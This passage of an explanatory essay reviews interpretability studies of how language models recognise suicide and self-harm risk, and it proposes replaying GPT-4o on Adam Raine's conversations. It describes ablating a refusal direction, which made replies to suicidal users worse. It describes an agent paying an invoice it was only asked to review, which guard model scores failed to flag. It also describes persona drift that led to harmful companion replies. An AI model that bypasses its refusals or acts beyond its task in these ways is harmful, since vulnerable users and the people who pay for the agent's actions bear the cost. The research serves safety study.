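In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) trained linear probes to look directly for self-harm in the activations of four small open models. They used 400 posts from the X-Sensitive dataset and 600 from the SH-Detection dataset. Half the posts in each set were about self-harm.

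A probe's score was the percentage of the time it rated a randomly chosen self-harm post above a randomly chosen control post, so guessing would score 50%. The best probe for each model scored 70% to 82% on X-Sensitive and 92% to 97% on SH-Detection. The probes worked best in the last few layers. Even small models evidently contain a good deal of information about whether a post concerns self-harm.

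The mistakes suggest the probes didn't measure danger to the writer very well. On X-Sensitive, they tended to miss self-harm posts that used figurative language, news reports or references to pop culture. They wrongly flagged mental health campaigns, posts with content warnings, and descriptions of someone else's crisis. The control posts in X-Sensitive contained none of the dataset's six kinds of sensitive content, which include drugs and profanity, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting sensitive content of any kind.

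These labels, like those used to train a moderation classifier, describe texts, not what happened to the people who wrote them. A better test would pair messages with nearly the same words, one from a person in danger and one from a novelist, so that the probe couldn't rely on vocabulary.

Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros didn't change any activations, so their results are evidence of recognition but not of its use. They also found that the direction for self-harm changes between layers. Directions from the first third and the last third of a network had an average similarity of 0.14 to 0.38, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Removing only an early direction could therefore leave most of a later one in place.

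### What a classifier's score can leave out

A moderation classifier has activations too, and they can contain information that its score doesn't reflect. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, found this in guard models, classifiers that developers run alongside a language model to catch unsafe behaviour. They studied AI agents that use software tools. For example, an agent asked to review an invoice might pay it instead, and nothing in the wording of the payment would look harmful.

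The researchers built pairs of records with identical messages and identical final actions. In one record of each pair, they removed information from the description of the tool the agent used, which made the action unsafe. Three guard models' scores picked out the unsafe record no better than chance. But a direction in the guard models' own activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly, and one in general-purpose language models' activations ranked up to 98%. When the researchers instead edited the description of a tool the agent never used, accuracy fell to near chance, as expected if the direction reflects the safety of the action.

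This is another reason to be careful with the 0% score for Adam Raine's last photograph. The classifier may have internally represented some sign of danger that didn't show up in its output, though if it received only the picture, there may have been no sign to detect.

Jiao and Anderson then built a detector from a linear probe and compared it with existing guard models on six benchmarks. Their score penalises both missed dangers and false alarms, and 100 is perfect. The probe averaged 80.7 and the best guard model 62.3, but the researchers had trained the probe on other examples from the same benchmarks. When they kept each benchmark out of the training data, the probe scored 62.6 and the guard model 61.1, so the probe lost almost all of its advantage.

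A suicidal teenager's messages are very different from tool use, but the same problem could easily arise with them. A probe trained on Reddit posts might work well on other Reddit posts but poorly on months of conversation with a chatbot.

### Removing refusal from replies to suicidal users

Goel and colleagues found that a response protocol improved replies much more than labels did. They also changed activations in two of their models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, to test whether the same internal mechanism caused the models to refuse both suicidal users and harmful requests.

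Researchers averaged each model's activations for 255 harmful instructions and for 255 harmless ones, excluding anything about suicide or self-harm. The difference between the two averages was a general refusal direction. Although it came from unrelated requests, it predicted fairly well which suicidal posts each model would refuse to engage with.

The researchers then removed this direction and generated new replies. For each model, they used every Reddit post it had originally refused to engage with and an equal number of others. The rates in the table are therefore not typical of all posts:

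| Percentage of replies to Reddit posts | Unchanged | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini: refused or didn't engage | 35.3 | 18.6 | 31.4 |
| Phi-4-mini: named the risk | 49.8 | 38.4 | 51.9 |
| Phi-4-mini: at least one fault | 44.7 | 71.4 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: refused or didn't engage | 34.0 | 0.3 | 30.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: named the risk | 73.7 | 52.6 | 74.5 |
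| Llama-3.1-8B: at least one fault | 48.2 | 71.9 | 46.4 |

Removing the refusal direction made both models engage more, but the replies became worse. The random changes had much smaller effects, so general disturbance can't explain most of the change. The refusal direction evidently affects how these models reply to suicidal users, even though nobody used suicidal messages to find it.

It is less clear why the models named the risk less often. The refusal direction might carry some information about danger. But a refusal may also name the risk as its reason, as in "I can't help with thoughts of suicide", so removing refusals could remove such sentences without affecting recognition. When the researchers used a direction from a different layer in Phi-4-mini, naming fell only to 44.7%, which wasn't a statistically significant change, while the share of faulty replies still rose to 68%. GPT-5-nano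 judged all of these outcomes from the replies alone.

The protocol seems to have done more than suppress refusal. It reduced activity along the refusal direction, so Goel and colleagues restored that activity while leaving the protocol in place. Phi-4-mini's refusal rate rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but it still named the risk in 99.8% of replies, and only 3.7% contained a fault. In Llama, the change didn't bring refusals back at all.

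These interventions show that the models used a refusal signal. To show that the models also used a representation of danger, researchers would need to find a direction that distinguishes users in danger from safe users, remove it, and see whether the replies become less careful.

Goel and colleagues also traced which internal concepts contributed to 20 replies by three other small models. They chose replies that took little account of the user's distress. In the seven from Qwen2.5-1.5B, concepts related to suicide risk were active and connected to concepts for crisis resources, but were only weakly linked to the part of the network behind generic phrases such as "you're not alone". If that is right, Qwen recognised the risk, but a template for supportive messages then shaped most of the reply.

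This evidence is very tentative, and the researchers describe their reading of it as provisional. There was no concept-tracing software for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so they ran its replies through a related model, Qwen3-1.7B. That model's first choice of word matched the one in the reply in only 38 of 70 cases. The researchers also didn't change any of the concepts to see what effect that would have.

### Fear and changes of character

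Two Anthropic studies from 2026 found internal signals that are more relevant to vulnerable users. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* identified patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions such as fear and calm. In one test, a user said they had taken a painkiller and asked for advice. The "afraid" pattern grew stronger as the researchers raised the stated dose towards dangerous levels.

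Because only the dose changed, the model must have represented something about how dangerous the amount was, not just the topic of medicine. That is good evidence of recognition, though the pattern might reflect the fear that people usually express in such situations rather than a judgment that this user was at risk. To test whether the model used the pattern in giving advice, researchers could suppress it at a dangerous dose and check whether the advice became less urgent.

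In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues studied how models drift from the helpful assistant character their developers trained them to play. They found a direction in three open models' activations that measures how close a model is to that character. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to it while helping with code, but drifted from it when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked about the model's nature.

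The researchers then limited how far the activations could move along this direction. The limit reduced harmful replies to prompts that pushed the models into other characters. In a simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B had become a distressed user's companion and responded supportively when the user hinted at suicide. Its reply was more appropriate when the researchers applied the limit.

The limit added no facts about the user and no advice on how to reply, so Llama must have been able to produce the better reply from what the user had already written. This fits the explanation of chatbot psychosis in which a long conversation changes the character the model is playing. It also suggests that the weight a model gives to danger may depend on that character, so a model could take a user's safety into account early in a conversation but not hundreds of replies later.

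We still don't know whether the drifted model recognised the danger. Researchers could run a danger probe on the same conversation with and without the limit. If the signal were equally strong both times, the drift would have weakened the signal's effect on the reply rather than the model's recognition of the danger.

### Replaying Adam Raine's conversations

None of these experiments measured the activations of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. OpenAI keeps its weights (the numbers that define a trained model) private, so outsiders can't probe it or change its activations. OpenAI also removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT in February 2026. Results from small open models make it more plausible that GPT-4o represented Adam's danger, since a larger model can usually represent more, but they can't establish whether it did so in his conversations.

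OpenAI could investigate this if it kept the weights, as could an independent expert if a court gave them access. The test would replay the conversations through the model:

1. Recover the exact version of GPT-4o that wrote each reply, along with everything in its context, including images, saved memories and OpenAI's instructions.
2. Feed in the original text, including ChatGPT's original replies, and record the activations at the end of each of Adam's messages, before the reply begins.
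3. Train a danger probe on other people's conversations. These should include long chats and safe users who write about suicide, such as novelists and nurses. Whole types of conversation should stay out of the training data so that researchers can check whether the probe works on unfamiliar ones.
4. Apply the probe to Adam's conversations.
5. Weaken and strengthen the danger signal, generate many new replies each time, and compare them with replies after random changes of the same size.

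The first step matters because a missing memory or a later version of the model could change the activations. The researchers could check their reconstruction by measuring the probabilities the model assigns to the words in ChatGPT's original replies. If those probabilities are very low, the researchers probably have the wrong version or an incomplete context.

The March exchange in which Adam said he was building a character might be the most revealing, because a change in the danger signal could indicate whether the model accepted this excuse. A second probe, trained to distinguish immediate danger from danger months away, could test whether GPT-4o detected on April 11 that Adam might die that night rather than in August.

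The fifth step would test whether the model recognized the danger only weakly or recognized it but gave it little weight. If strengthening the signal made the replies much safer, the model could act on danger but hadn't recognized it strongly enough. If the replies stayed careless even with a strong signal, weak recognition couldn't explain them. The model might have given the danger little weight, but it might also have followed a rule from training or not known a better reply.

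The researchers would have to keep the changes small, because large ones can damage the model, and a careless reply from a damaged model is not evidence of how much weight it gives to danger. When Goel and colleagues added the refusal direction to Phi-4-mini at the highest strength they tried, 62.5% of its replies to Reddit posts became repetitive or garbled.

A negative result would be less informative than a positive one. If a linear probe found no danger signal, GPT-4o might still have represented the danger in a more complicated form. If removing the signal had no effect, the model might have drawn the same information from another pattern, because Adam's words would still be in its context.

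OpenAI has a stake in the answer, so an outside expert should choose the messages and write down how to interpret each result before anyone runs the test. The researchers could publish the probe's readings and their ratings of the new replies without releasing the replies, some of which could be dangerous.
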